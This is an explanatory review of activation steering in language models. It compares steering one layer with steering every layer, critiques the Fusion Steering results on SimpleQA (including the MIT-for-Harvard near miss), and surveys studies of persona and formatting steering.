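# Steering one transformer layer or every layer, and why steered models name related but wrong entities

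## How steering works and what a fair comparison of layers requires

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. It leaves the user's prompt and the weights the model learned in training unchanged. Researchers have used steering to increase or decrease flattery of users, to reduce toxic text and, more recently, to push models towards correct answers to factual questions.

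A language model processes text in a series of layers, and an experimenter can steer it by intervening at one layer, several or all of them. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether steering more layers gives more control, and many of them vary other things along with the layers. Steering towards the right answer also sometimes produces a related wrong one. In *Fusion Steering*, Chang and Yasin (2025) report a case in which a model steered at every layer answered MIT when the right answer was Harvard.

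### Layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process these vectors layer by layer. Meta's Llama-3-8B, which many steering experiments use, has 32 layers.

Each layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token on its own. Neither overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an output and adds it on, so that the vector at every token position is a running total. This running total is the residual stream. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the work of one layer as two additions, which in simplified notation are:

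h_mid = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h_next = h_mid + FeedForward(Norm(h_mid))

"Norm" rescales the vector to a standard size before the module uses it. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and converts it into a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores determine how likely each token is to come next.

### Adding a vector

Steering puts one more term into the running total. At a chosen layer, the experimenter replaces h with

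h' = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and the coefficient α sets how far to push along it. A negative α pushes the opposite way.

The usual recipe for v is a subtraction. The experimenter collects pairs of inputs, one showing the wanted behaviour (x⁺) and one showing its opposite (x⁻), records the activation a(x) at the same layer for each, and averages the differences over all N pairs:

v = (1/N) Σ [a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)]

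This is a difference-in-means vector. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built theirs from multiple-choice questions. One question is whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. One copy of the prompt ends with the letter for "yes", the other with the letter for "no", and the researchers record the activations at that letter. The copies are otherwise identical, so subtracting one set of activations from the other cancels most of what they have in common, and averaging over hundreds of questions removes much of the remaining noise. Much of the later work uses their method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), as its baseline.

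The contrast between the two sets of prompts determines what remains after the subtraction. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) illustrates this with a vector meant to move a model from the word "treasury" to the word "bank". Both sets of prompts ask the model to guess a word from clues, and both include "money" and "finance". Only the bank prompts include "teller", and only the treasury prompts include "bonds". The shared clues should cancel, leaving a vector for the difference between the two related words. If the contrast had been between banks and gardening, the vector would presumably have pointed towards finance in general and done little to favour "bank" over "treasury". The same difficulty arises when trying to get one particular fact out of a model.

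### What the later layers do to a push

Each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it, so the term αv is still there at the end. But αv also changes what the later layers add, because they compute their outputs from the stream that contains it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues express the final scores as a function of h + αv + R(α), where R(α) is everything the later layers add, including the changes αv causes. Normalisation keeps R(α) bounded however large α becomes. When α is large enough, αv therefore outweighs the other terms, and the model's output comes to depend on v alone, whatever the prompt.

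At moderate strengths, R(α) matters a lot. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) tracked it in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using vectors trained to improve the model's mathematical reasoning. The researchers injected a vector at one layer and measured how it shifted the activations at each later layer, relative to an unsteered run. They compared the directions of these shifts by cosine, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for right angles. One layer after the injection, the shift was almost the same for every token, with cosines of at least 0.8 to the average shift. At later layers its direction changed and varied more between tokens, though the cosines stayed above 0.3. The shift was also nearly at right angles to the vectors trained for those later layers, so injecting a vector early does not simply reproduce the effect of injecting the one trained for a later layer.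 Even so, the average shifts at the end of the network were similar (cosine 0.75 or more) wherever the vector was injected, except at the last layer.

Later layers may also undo part of a push. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared steering with prompt instructions, such as an instruction to be sycophantic. They measured the distance between the activation shifts caused by steering and by the instruction, scaled so that an unsteered run scores 1 and a closer match scores lower. With single-layer steering, the distance jumped above 1 at the steered layer, then fell below 1 in later layers. Heyman and Vandeputte take this as a sign that the model can partly return from an unusual state to its ordinary behaviour. If so, repeating a push at every layer gives the network much less room to correct it than pushing at one layer does.

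### One layer, every layer, or three groups

Single-layer steering applies the formula at one layer. Full-layer steering applies it at every layer, usually with a different vector for each but the same coefficient. Segmented steering, which Chang and Yasin introduced alongside their full-layer version, also applies it at every layer but sets the coefficient separately for the early, middle and late layers. In their 26-layer model, these are layers 0–8, 9–17 and 18–25.

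Chang and Yasin's formula has two settings: a "steering strength" γ that scales the shift, and a "fusion weight" α that blends the shifted activation with the original one. Substituting one equation into the other shows that the model receives its original activation plus αγ times the shift. Because only the product αγ matters, full-layer steering in effect has one adjustable strength and segmented steering has three.

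Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, steered single layers partly because steering several adds settings and requires considering how the interventions interact. Steering several layers also makes results harder to interpret. A study that moves from one layer to many may change which layers it steers, the total steering strength, and whether the vectors are computed separately or trained together. Any of these changes can cause a difference in the outcome.

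### How the dose grows with the number of layers

The dose is the total size of the push. Three steering vectors of length 1, each added at a different layer, sum to a push of length 3 if they all point the same way, or √3 (about 1.73) if they are at right angles to one another. Real steering vectors fall in between. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, found an average cosine of 0.65 between the difference-in-means vectors of layers 13 to 19 in Llama-3-8B.

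If K vectors each have length 1 and every pair has cosine c, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. For three vectors with c = 0.65, this is 3 + 6 × 0.65 = 6.9, so the sum has a length of about 2.63. Steering at three layers with the same coefficient therefore gives a total push more than two and a half times as large as steering at one.

Nelwan and Wicaksono ran their experiments under two schedules, one with a coefficient of 1 at each layer and one with 1/√K. Scaling by 1/√3 reduces the length of the sum of the three vectors to about 1.52. This is still about 50% above 1, because dividing by √K equalises the dose only for vectors at right angles. At a cosine of 0.65, each vector would need a coefficient of about 0.38 to bring the length to 1.

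| Layers steered | Sum at cosine 0 | Sum at cosine 0.65 | Sum at cosine 0.65, each vector scaled by 1/√K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 2.63 | 1.52 |
| 7 | 2.65 | 5.86 | 2.21 |
| 32 | 5.66 | 26.0 | 4.60 |

The bottom row is only a thought experiment, since nothing suggests that vectors from a model's first and last layers resemble each other as closely as those from layers 13 to 19. The whole calculation gives only a rough idea of scale, because it adds the vectors as if they all entered the stream at the same point and ignores what the layers in between do to the push. Sinii and colleagues saw pushes change direction and spread as they passed through the layers, and Heyman and Vandeputte saw signs that the model partly reverses them.

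Steering every layer applies a stronger total push than steering one, unless the experimenter lowers the strength. If steering every layer then works better than steering one, the extra strength may be the reason. It may also be the reason if the text comes out garbled, and weaker steering at every layer might have worked well. Panickssery and colleagues had to limit their coefficients even at a single layer, because larger ones made the text worse.

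Steering strength, α, can affect which word the model produces as well as how fluent the text is. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed a simplified model mathematically and found that the probability of most words rises to a peak and then falls as α grows. Words outside the target concept peak at a lower α than words inside it. They found the same rise and fall in real language models. Two experiments that use the same vector at different strengths could therefore produce different top answers.

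### Equal coefficients are not equal pushes

Setting the same α at two single layers does not make their doses equal either. The residual stream grows as layers add to it, and *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that its length increased exponentially with depth in every model tested. A push that is large relative to an early layer's activation may therefore be tiny relative to a late one's. Scaling the coefficient to the size of the stream creates the opposite problem. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the activations of a two-billion-parameter model had a length of about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24, so the same grid of coefficients applied about 2.5 times as much force at layer 24. The study attributes the incoherent text at layer 24 to this extra force.

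One remedy is to state the push as a fraction of the activation it changes. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does this for each token, and *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports strength relative to the typical length of the residual stream at the steered layer. In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026), the vectors that changed a model's writing style were 18% to 36% as long as the activations they altered.

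Relative strength makes single layers comparable, but it leaves open how to compare steering one layer with steering thirty. Heyman and Vandeputte instead matched their methods by side effects. For each method, they searched for the coefficient at which the steered text reached a fixed coherence score, such as 80, and then measured how strongly the text showed the intended trait. This gives each method a suitable strength without requiring a theory of how the effects of steering add up across layers. It is probably the fairest of these approaches, provided that every method gets an equally thorough search.

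### Separate or joint vectors

Experimenters compute a difference-in-means vector from an unsteered run. If they compute one for every layer and apply them all, each vector after the first is added to a residual stream that earlier vectors have already changed. The vector for layer 15 may repeat a correction that the vector for layer 14 has just made, or correct something that is no longer there.

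Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, attribute the poor performance of separately fitted interventions on new inputs to this mismatch. They instead train the interventions at all layers together on a single objective, so that each early intervention is trained with its effects on later layers taken into account. A sequential procedure falls between these two approaches. The experimenter fixes the intervention at one layer, then reruns the model with it in place before computing the next.

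Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TopoSteer*, tried both simultaneous and sequential steering with difference-in-means vectors, on questions about a model's persona. With three layers chosen by their main method, recomputing the vectors changed the average probability of the intended answer by less than 2.5 percentage points in each of five models, and lowered it in four of them. The sequential version could also choose different layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recomputing, but it suggests that the mismatch has little effect when only two or three layers are steered. Steering every layer gives the mismatch many more chances to build up, so joint training could help more there. But a study that compares jointly trained vectors at every layer with a difference-in-means vector at one layer can't separate the effect of the training method from the effect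 of steering more layers.

### Near misses and spillover

Steering towards a fact can go wrong in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is a near miss, in which an experimenter steers a model towards the right answer to a question and the model names a related but wrong entity. For example, suppose a model wrongly answers that Marie Curie was born in Paris. An experimenter steers it towards the right answer, Warsaw, and the steered model says Kraków.

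Suppose the steering works and the model says Warsaw. With the same vector still in place, someone asks where Copernicus was born. The unsteered model correctly answered Toruń, but the steered model says Warsaw again. This effect is called spillover because the intervention also changed the answer to a question it should have left alone.

Either failure can occur without the other. Steering may produce Kraków instead of Warsaw without changing answers involving Copernicus, or it may produce Warsaw but also change answers involving many famous Poles. To find near misses, a researcher has to examine the wrong answers to the target question, since Kraków and gibberish are both simply wrong in an accuracy score. To find spillover, the researcher needs a second set of questions whose answers should not change. Such sets are common in research on knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights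 so that it gives a new answer to a factual question.

The two failures may still share a cause. If a model represents Warsaw and Kraków in overlapping ways, steering toward one could also make the other more likely. Similarly, steering applied to Curie could affect Copernicus if the model's representations of the two people overlap. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that steering can shift concepts that are entangled with the target in the model's activations. Evidence of spillover makes it more plausible that related entities lie close enough together for a near miss. However, most tests of spillover cannot show whether the model would pick the neighbour over the target, because they start from an intervention that already produces the intended answer. Chang and Yasin built a fresh set of vectors for each question and used it on that question alone, so their results can contain near misses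 but no spillover.

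## The experiment that raised the question: Fusion Steering on SimpleQA

Most steering research tries to change a model's traits or manner, such as flattery or politeness. In May 2025, Chang and Yasin, at Johns Hopkins University, tried to make a small model state particular facts that it had just got wrong. Segmented steering produced more correct answers than full-layer steering. In one case, full-layer steering produced MIT instead of Harvard, which they took as a hint that steering every layer uniformly may bring up entities related to the correct one.

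### Questions the model had failed

The questions come from SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions written by human annotators (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). Each question needed a single, undisputed answer that would not change over time. The annotator saw four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one was wrong. A second annotator then answered it independently, and the team dropped it if the two annotators' answers differed. This procedure favours obscure facts. One question asks for the name of the woman the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. GPT-4o-mini, then one of OpenAI's smaller models, got 8.6% of the questions right.

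Chang and Yasin put 500 of these questions to Gemma-2-2B-IT, a Google model with about two billion parameters. Another model, Mistral Small 3.1, graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Chang and Yasin kept the 260 questions with incorrect answers and dropped the other 240, so the experiment can't show whether steering ever turns a right answer into a wrong one.

A model of this size probably never stored most of these facts. If so, steering had to supply them rather than just help Gemma recall them.

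### A push made from the right answer

For each question, Chang and Yasin gave Gemma the question together with the correct answer and had it write an explanation. They then fed the question, answer and explanation back to the model as one text and recorded the activations at every layer. The reference vector for layer l is the average over the tokens of the answer and the explanation, leaving out the question:

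h_l = (1/|T|) Σ a_{l,t}, summed over the tokens t in T

Next they ran the model on the question alone. At each layer they took the average activation over all token positions, μ_l, and computed a shift towards the reference:

Δ_l = γ(h_l − μ_l)

They added this shift to every token's activation and blended the result with the original activation, using the fusion weight α. The two steps together come to

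a_final = a_original + αγ(h_l − μ_l)

The search could set α and γ anywhere from 0.01 to 1, so the product αγ could range from 0.0001 to 1. At αγ = 1, the average activation at a layer equals the reference h_l, because the average of a + (h_l − μ_l) is μ_l + (h_l − μ_l) = h_l. At αγ = 0.25, the average moves a quarter of the way from μ_l to h_l. Every token receives the same shift, so the differences between tokens don't change.

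How the pushes at successive layers combine depends on whether μ_l is computed during the steered run or in an earlier, unsteered run, and the published equations are consistent with both. If it is computed during the steered run, a push at layer 9 moves the stream towards the reference and so reduces the shift at layer 10. If it comes from an unsteered run, each layer adds its full shift regardless of the other pushes, and the total can grow well past the amount needed at any one layer.

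The vector also subtracts only the average of the model's run on the question, whereas a difference-in-means vector subtracts a matched counterexample. It therefore retains everything that separates an answer with its explanation from a bare question, including the expository style, the details of the subject and the answer itself. It also retains what Harvard has in common with MIT, which subtracting a matched text naming the wrong university would have removed.

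The answer's own tokens also contribute little to the average, about 3% if "Harvard University" takes two tokens and the explanation takes sixty. The explanation's tokens carry some information about the answer, because attention brings it forward from earlier positions and the explanation may repeat the name. But Gemma generated the explanation, and if it couldn't correctly name the university that had honoured someone, the reasons it gave may well be fabricated.

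Activations from a run with the right answer can carry that answer. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested this in a Qwen model and a Llama model. After every remaining layer, it replaced the final token's activation with its value from the correct prompt, and both models then chose the target answer on all 64 test prompts. This intervention is far more exact than Fusion Steering, which shifts every token's activations towards an average. The study notes that its result doesn't show that the activation at any single layer is enough.

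### Five tries per question

Chang and Yasin tuned the strengths separately for each question with Optuna, a program that searches for good settings. Each method got five trials per question, and they kept the setting with the best score on

0.7 × token overlap − 0.3 × normalised perplexity

Token overlap measures how closely the output's wording matches the correct answer. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, here GPT-2, so fluent text scores low. Tuning alone takes 2,600 generations, because each of the two methods gets five trials on each of the 260 questions.

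Full-layer steering had two numbers to tune and segmented steering had six, but in effect full-layer steering had one strength and segmented steering had three. Full-layer steering is then the special case of segmented steering in which all three strengths are equal, so with an exhaustive search, segmented steering could never do worse on the tuning score.

Five trials are far from exhaustive. Optuna's default search method draws its first ten trials at random, so if Chang and Yasin kept the default, each question got five random guesses. Segmented steering would still have had an advantage. The search keeps the best of five, and segmented steering's guesses are more varied, so they have more chances to hit the answer. If α and γ are uniform random draws, their product would exceed 0.5 across the whole network in about 16% of full-layer trials. In about 40% of segmented trials, it would exceed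 0.5 in at least one third of the network, usually with weaker steering elsewhere.

### Results under two scorings

For the main result, Mistral Small 3.1 graded each output from 1 ("totally wrong, irrelevant, or hallucinated") to 5 (fully correct). The composite score averages two numbers, token overlap and the grade divided by 5, and an output counts as accurate if its composite score is at least 0.6. Chang and Yasin also applied the stricter rubric they used to select the questions, which accepts only fully correct answers.

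| Outputs that passed, of 260 | Unsteered | Full-layer | Segmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite score of at least 0.6 | 9 (3.5%) | 42 (16.2%) | 66 (25.4%) |
| Correct on the strict rubric | 0 | 24 (9.2%) | 34 (13.1%) |
| Token overlap of at least 0.5 | 53 (20.4%) | 97 (37.3%) | 113 (43.5%) |

Segmented steering has the best result in every row. The unsteered model had to score zero on the strict rubric, because Chang and Yasin chose 260 questions on which this rubric had already marked Gemma wrong, and in their set-up the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

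The composite score is lenient. At least 32 of the 66 segmented-steering outputs that it counted as accurate were not fully correct on the strict rubric, nor were any of the nine from the unsteered model. An output with the lowest grade can still reach the cut-off of 0.6, because the grade contributes 0.1 and complete token overlap adds 0.5. A garbled string that contains the right word can therefore count as accurate.

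Token overlap alone is even weaker, since 53 of the unsteered model's 260 wrong answers scored 0.5 or higher. If it counts shared words, "University of London" matches half of "Harvard University" and "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" matches none of it, so London is rated the closer answer.

Both steering methods also produced more outputs with the worst grade, 1, than the unsteered model did, along with many more graded 3, 4 or 5. The unsteered model mostly got 2s, for fluent but wrong answers. The strict rubric is the better measure of whether steering can elicit a fact, and the two methods differ by ten questions on it.

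### Harvard, MIT and a row of sevens

One of the 260 questions asks which university gave the Ghanaian artist El Anatsui an honorary doctorate in 2016. The answer is Harvard. The unsteered model rewrote the question as multiple choice, with Oxford, Cambridge, Edinburgh and London as the options, and picked the University of London. Full-layer steering produced a fluent passage about El Anatsui's use of discarded materials that named MIT, while segmented steering produced a similar passage that named Harvard.

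Chang and Yasin write that full-layer shifts "may overgeneralize or retrieve semantically adjacent but factually incorrect entities". They think segmented steering was more precise in this example, "likely due to its fine-grained control". They present both remarks as conjectures, and both are based on this one example.

In the paper's other published example, segmented steering did worse. The question asks in which episode of the third American season of the reality show *The Circle* the contestant Vince entered the game. The right answer is Episode 7. The unsteered model and full-layer steering both gave Episode 4, in good English. Segmented steering produced a long row of dots followed by "7…7..7.7.7.7.7".

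Chang and Yasin partly attribute this to greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. They also suspect that the explanations in the reference activations pushed the model towards a long answer, which it filled by repeating the one token that the steering favoured. The output is also consistent with steering that was too strong, since Taimeskhanov and colleagues list probability concentrating on a few tokens as a sign of excessive strength.

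The tuning score would have favoured such an output. If normalised perplexity runs from 0 to 1, a fluent answer with no overlap scores at most 0, while gibberish with complete overlap scores at least 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The search would therefore select a row of sevens over "Episode 4". A search that gave more weight to fluency, or that used the strict rubric, might have selected weaker steering.

### Does MIT come from steering every layer?

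The method that answered MIT and segmented steering, which answered Harvard, both shift activations at all 26 layers and use the same reference vectors. They differ only in whether the three groups of layers must share a strength. The conjecture attributes the MIT answer to shifting activations across the whole network, but both methods do that, so it doesn't explain why their answers differ. Segmented steering might do better because the best strength varies with depth, or because a search with more freedom finds better settings. Its advantage isn't evidence that steering fewer layers would help. To test that, the experiment needed a third method that steered a single layer with the same references and the same number of trials. Other researchers have made this comparison with other methods and tasks.

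Steering strength may also explain the El Anatsui example. The published account doesn't give the strengths that the search chose, so full-layer steering may have been stronger or weaker than segmented steering. Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed, for vectors at a single layer, that changing the strength alone can change which word a model ranks first.

The search rewarded overlap with "Harvard University", so it would probably have kept any fluent output that named Harvard. It returned MIT, which suggests that none of the five full-layer trials on this question produced the right name, even with a push built from the right answer. But five trials cover few strengths, and another might have produced Harvard.

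It is also unclear whether steering made the answer more "adjacent". The question asks for a university, so any fluent wrong answer will probably be one. The unsteered model named London, Oxford and Cambridge, which are all adjacent to Harvard in that sense. MIT is closer, since it is another famous university in the same American city. The conjecture holds only if full-layer steering regularly produces that extra closeness, which one case can't establish.

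Showing that full-layer steering brings up closely related entities would take a count, which Chang and Yasin did not make. Full-layer steering left 236 answers short of correct on the strict rubric, and segmented steering left 226. Someone who didn't know which method had produced each answer could sort these, along with the unsteered model's 260 wrong answers, into related entities, unrelated entities, garbled text and non-answers. If full-layer steering does bring up closely related entities, they should make up a larger share of its errors than of the unsteered model's. To support the contrast with segmented steering, the share should also be larger than in that method's errors. However, the share could rise without any new near misses if steering corrected many unrelated answers and left the existing near misses unchanged.

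Only some of the benchmark's questions suit such a count. Wei and colleagues classified 32.8% of SimpleQA's answers as dates and 15.3% as numbers, and it is hard to say what a neighbouring entity would be for these. Episode 4 is numerically close to Episode 7, but the unsteered model gave the same answer, and the two episodes are not related concepts in the way that MIT and Harvard are. People, places and other answers make up the remaining 52%. If the 260 questions have the same mix, about 135 of them could show the kind of near miss the conjecture describes.

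### What the right answer contributed

Chang and Yasin used the correct answer twice, first to build the push and then to choose among the five outputs. They acknowledge that the correct answer is often unavailable in practice. Anyone who already has it doesn't need the model to produce it. The experiment is therefore better understood as a test of whether steering activations can make a model give a known answer than as a way to make a model more truthful.

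Nelwan and Wicaksono choose layers by trying them and scoring each against the known right answer, which is called oracle selection. Because nobody can do this once a model is in use, they treat the results as an upper bound and as training data for a second system that picks layers from the prompt alone. Chang and Yasin's search chooses strengths in a similar way, so their percentages are also best read as an upper bound, although with five trials the real one may be somewhat higher.

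Choosing the best of five outputs could raise the scores even if the push contained no information about the answer. The unsteered model had one attempt at each question, while each steered method had five, and the tuning score selected the attempt closest to the correct wording. Randomly changing the activations would also vary the answer between trials and occasionally produce the right one. A control with random vectors of the same length and the same five trials would show how many of the 24 and 34 correct answers came from chance. The number is probably small for obscure names and dates, which a model rarely guesses correctly, and larger for questions with few plausible answers, such as the episode of a television series.

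### A difference of ten questions

Chang and Yasin ran no significance test because, they said, their set-up was deterministic. That is not a good reason. Rerunning the same 260 questions with the same settings would give the same outputs, but the totals still depend on which questions were sampled from SimpleQA.

We can roughly check whether these gaps are significant by treating the two methods as if each had answered its own independent set of 260 questions. The statistic z is the difference between the two success rates divided by its standard error, and values beyond about 1.96 are conventionally considered significant. On the strict rubric, 34 successes against 24 give a z of about 1.4, so a gap of this size could easily be chance. Token overlap gives about the same z. On the composite score, 66 successes against 42 give a z of about 2.6, which would be unusual if the methods were equally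 good.

In fact both methods answered the same questions, and a proper test would use the pairs. The questions that both got right, or both got wrong, then drop out. What counts is b, the number that only segmented steering got right, and c, the number that only full-layer steering got right:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

On the strict rubric, b − c is 10, but b + c depends on how many questions both methods got right, which is unknown. If segmented steering got all of full-layer steering's 24 questions right and ten more, z is 10/√10, or about 3.2. If they got none of the same questions right, z is 10/√58, or about 1.3. For z to reach 1.96, they would need to share at least 16 of the 24, or at least 19 for significance on the exact version of the test, which is safer with numbers this small. That much overlap is quite possible, since some questions are easier to steer than others.

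The composite result exceeds the conventional significance threshold whatever the pairing, since its z lies between 24/√108 (about 2.3) and 24/√24 (about 4.9). Segmented steering very probably scores higher on this measure. But half of the composite score is token overlap, which the search was already maximising on the same questions, and garbled text can pass the measure. It therefore remains uncertain whether segmented steering yields more correct answers.

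Errors in the benchmark add some noise. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, for example because they are ambiguous or their sources disagree, which would be about eight of the 260. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found a higher share. Of the 1,218 questions left after earlier filtering, they removed 101 because they were ambiguous or their sources pointed to different answers. They had favoured questions that leading models got wrong, which probably raised the share of faulty ones. They also found many near-duplicates, including 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. If a reference answer is wrong, Fusion Steering pushes the model towards a falsehood and the grader counts it as a success. Both methods face this problem equally, but their scores differ by only ten questions, so a few faulty ones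 matter to the comparison.

Grading is another source of error. Haas and colleagues had SimpleQA's original grader mark each response ten times, at a setting that made its verdicts vary, and read the responses whose verdicts varied most. These included right answers with extra information attached. Steered Gemma tends to write that kind of answer, since its reference activations include an explanation and it could use up to 100 tokens. Wei and colleagues had checked 300 of their grader's verdicts by hand and disagreed with two. Chang and Yasin used a different grader, Mistral Small 3.1, and report no such check.

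Much of this could be settled without a new experiment. Chang and Yasin state that they released their code and the outputs of all three conditions for all 260 questions. Those outputs should supply the pairs for a significance test, and a reader could also count the near misses among the wrong answers. Nobody appears to have published either analysis, or a replication on another model. Nelwan and Wicaksono's August 2026 review of work on choosing layers doesn't mention Fusion Steering.

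## Three direct comparisons of one layer with every layer

Chang and Yasin did not try steering a single layer. Three studies from 2026 compare steering one layer with steering every layer, and their results differ. In a study of personas and instructions, steering every layer usually worked better, often by a wide margin. In a study that used steering to generate training data, the two approaches worked almost equally well. In a study of writing style, steering every layer helped one model a great deal, made little difference to another and harmed a third.

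### Training a push to imitate a prompt

An instruction such as "be sycophantic" changes a model's activations, and Heyman and Vandeputte treat that change as a kind of steering. They run the model on the same response with and without the instruction, then subtract one set of activations from the other to get the exact shift that the instruction caused at each layer and token. The shift varies a lot between tokens. In their sycophancy examples, it was largest at sentence boundaries and at points where the response could become more or less sycophantic, and very small at many other tokens.

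An ordinary steering vector pushes every token equally hard, adding αv to each activation h. Heyman and Vandeputte compared this constant steering with their own prompt steering replacement (PSR) models, which compute a separate strength λ(h) for each token:

h' = h + α λ(h) v, with λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

Training sets w and b as well as v, and the push is zero wherever w · h + b is negative.

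They trained both kinds with two objectives. One minimises the mean squared error (MSE) between the steered activations and those that the instruction produced. The other maximises the likelihood of the response that the instructed model wrote, without comparing activations. For full-layer steering, they trained the vectors for all layers jointly.

Joint training matters because what a vector must add depends on whether other layers are steered too. By layer 16, an instruction's effect has built up over sixteen layers, and a vector at layer 16 alone must supply all of it. In full-layer steering, each vector needs to supply only what the instruction adds at its own layer. For example, if an instruction adds one unit in the same direction at each of three layers, steering only the third layer requires a push of 3, while steering all three requires a push of 1 at each.

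Difference-in-means vectors measure the accumulated shift, which in this example is 1, 2 and 3 at successive layers. Applying all of them gives a total push of 6, twice the intended 3. With 32 layers, the total would be 16.5 times the intended shift if the pushes simply added up. Joint training can avoid this double counting because it fits the later vectors with the earlier pushes already in the residual stream.

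The trained vectors are consistent with this account. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, the vectors trained to act alone at layer 16 were nearly at right angles to the vectors joint training produced for that layer. A vector taken from a jointly trained set would therefore probably work poorly on its own.

### Persona traits at matched coherence

Heyman and Vandeputte took their persona tests from *Persona Vectors*, by Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025). The tests measure whether steering can make a model evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. Each trait has 20 questions, with ten responses sampled per question. Judge models scored each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence.

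Heyman and Vandeputte compared trait scores at matched coherence, once at a coherence score of 80 and once at the prompted model's coherence. The second target was stricter, since every method scored lower on the trait there. The table gives trait scores at the prompted model's coherence, with scores at a coherence of 80 in brackets. All its trained vectors use the MSE objective.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
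|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, difference-in-means | 28.9 (46.1) | 30.2 (49.8) | 34.8 (74.8) |
| One layer, trained, constant | 57.4 (79.3) | 50.1 (89.0) | 48.8 (71.6) |
| One layer, trained, token-specific | 66.8 (91.1) | 74.7 (98.8) | 60.9 (83.3) |
| Every layer, trained, constant | 95.8 (98.9) | 91.3 (98.9) | 83.6 (96.1) |
| Every layer, trained, token-specific | 92.5 (98.6) | 96.4 (99.2) | 83.9 (96.8) |
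| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

At the stricter coherence target, steering every layer beat steering one by 22 to 41 points between otherwise comparable methods. It also beat prompting in five of six cases. At a coherence of 80 the gaps were smaller, and on Llama-3.1-8B the two token-specific methods scored almost the same, at 98.8 and 99.2. That is partly because the maximum score is 100, but it also means that steering one layer was enough to produce the traits in that model. Steering every layer mainly helped to produce them while keeping the text coherent.

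Token-specific strengths helped a lot when steering one layer but made little difference when steering every layer. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that when every layer receives a constant push, the network itself redistributes the effect to the appropriate tokens.

Training accounts for more than a third of the difference between the top and bottom of the table. On Llama-3.2-3B, jointly trained constant vectors at every layer scored 67 points higher than a difference-in-means vector at one layer. Replacing the difference-in-means vector with a trained constant one, at the same layer and on the same tokens, raised the score from 28.9 to 55.2.

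The remaining gap also has more than one possible cause. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers, so constant full-layer steering has 28 times as many trained numbers as single-layer steering. Heyman and Vandeputte did not test full-layer steering with untrained vectors, or with vectors trained separately and then combined. Their results show that a jointly trained set beats a single trained vector, but not how much of the benefit depends on joint training.

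### Concepts and formatting instructions

AxBench tests a wider range of targets, with 500 concepts for each of two Gemma models. Its score runs from 0 to 2 and combines judgements of how strongly the concept appears, how fluent the text is and how well it answers the prompt. Steering every layer beat steering one layer in all eight like-for-like comparisons (two models, two objectives, and constant or token-specific strength). On Gemma-2-2B, the best method that steered every layer scored 0.871, prompting scored 0.731, and the best of Heyman and Vandeputte's single-layer methods scored 0.618. On Gemma-2-9B, the scores were 1.120, 1.075 and 0.903, in the same order.

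The training objective sometimes mattered more than whether one layer or every layer was steered. On Gemma-2-9B, single-layer steering trained with MSE scored about 0.90, ahead of both full-layer methods trained on likelihood (0.757 and 0.827). On Gemma-2-2B, MSE was the worse objective for a single layer. A comparison that used only one objective could have greatly overstated or understated the benefit of steering more layers.

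The exceptions come mostly from IFEval, which uses a script to check whether a model follows formatting instructions, such as writing in capitals or avoiding commas. For this test, Heyman and Vandeputte fixed α at 1 and did not match coherence. Steering every layer still gave higher accuracy than steering one layer in 15 of 16 like-for-like comparisons. The table shows the methods trained on likelihood, with coherence in brackets.

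| Model | One layer, constant | Every layer, constant | One layer, token-specific | Every layer, token-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 11.6 (91.6) | 61.9 (90.0) | 62.8 (89.1) | 69.0 (85.4) |
| Gemma-2-2b | 10.7 (94.5) | 36.9 (90.5) | 54.9 (89.5) | 68.7 (90.6) |
| Mistral-7B | 19.0 (89.2) | 69.2 (81.1) | 62.7 (87.6) | 61.1 (84.1) |
| Gemma-2-9b | 13.4 (96.7) | 50.4 (94.4) | 66.1 (95.5) | 71.9 (82.3) |

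The one reversal was on Mistral-7B, where token-specific steering was slightly more accurate at one layer than at every layer, and also more coherent. On Gemma-2-9b, extending token-specific steering to every layer raised accuracy by 5.8 points but lowered coherence by 13.2 points. The drop in coherence seems to come from the likelihood objective rather than the number of layers, because full-layer steering trained with MSE reached almost the same accuracy, 71.3, with a coherence of 95.1.

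In three of the four models, steering one layer with token-specific strengths also beat steering every layer with constant strengths. Many formatting instructions depend on what happens at a few tokens, such as the first word or the start of a new section, so the choice of tokens to steer may matter more for them than the number of layers.

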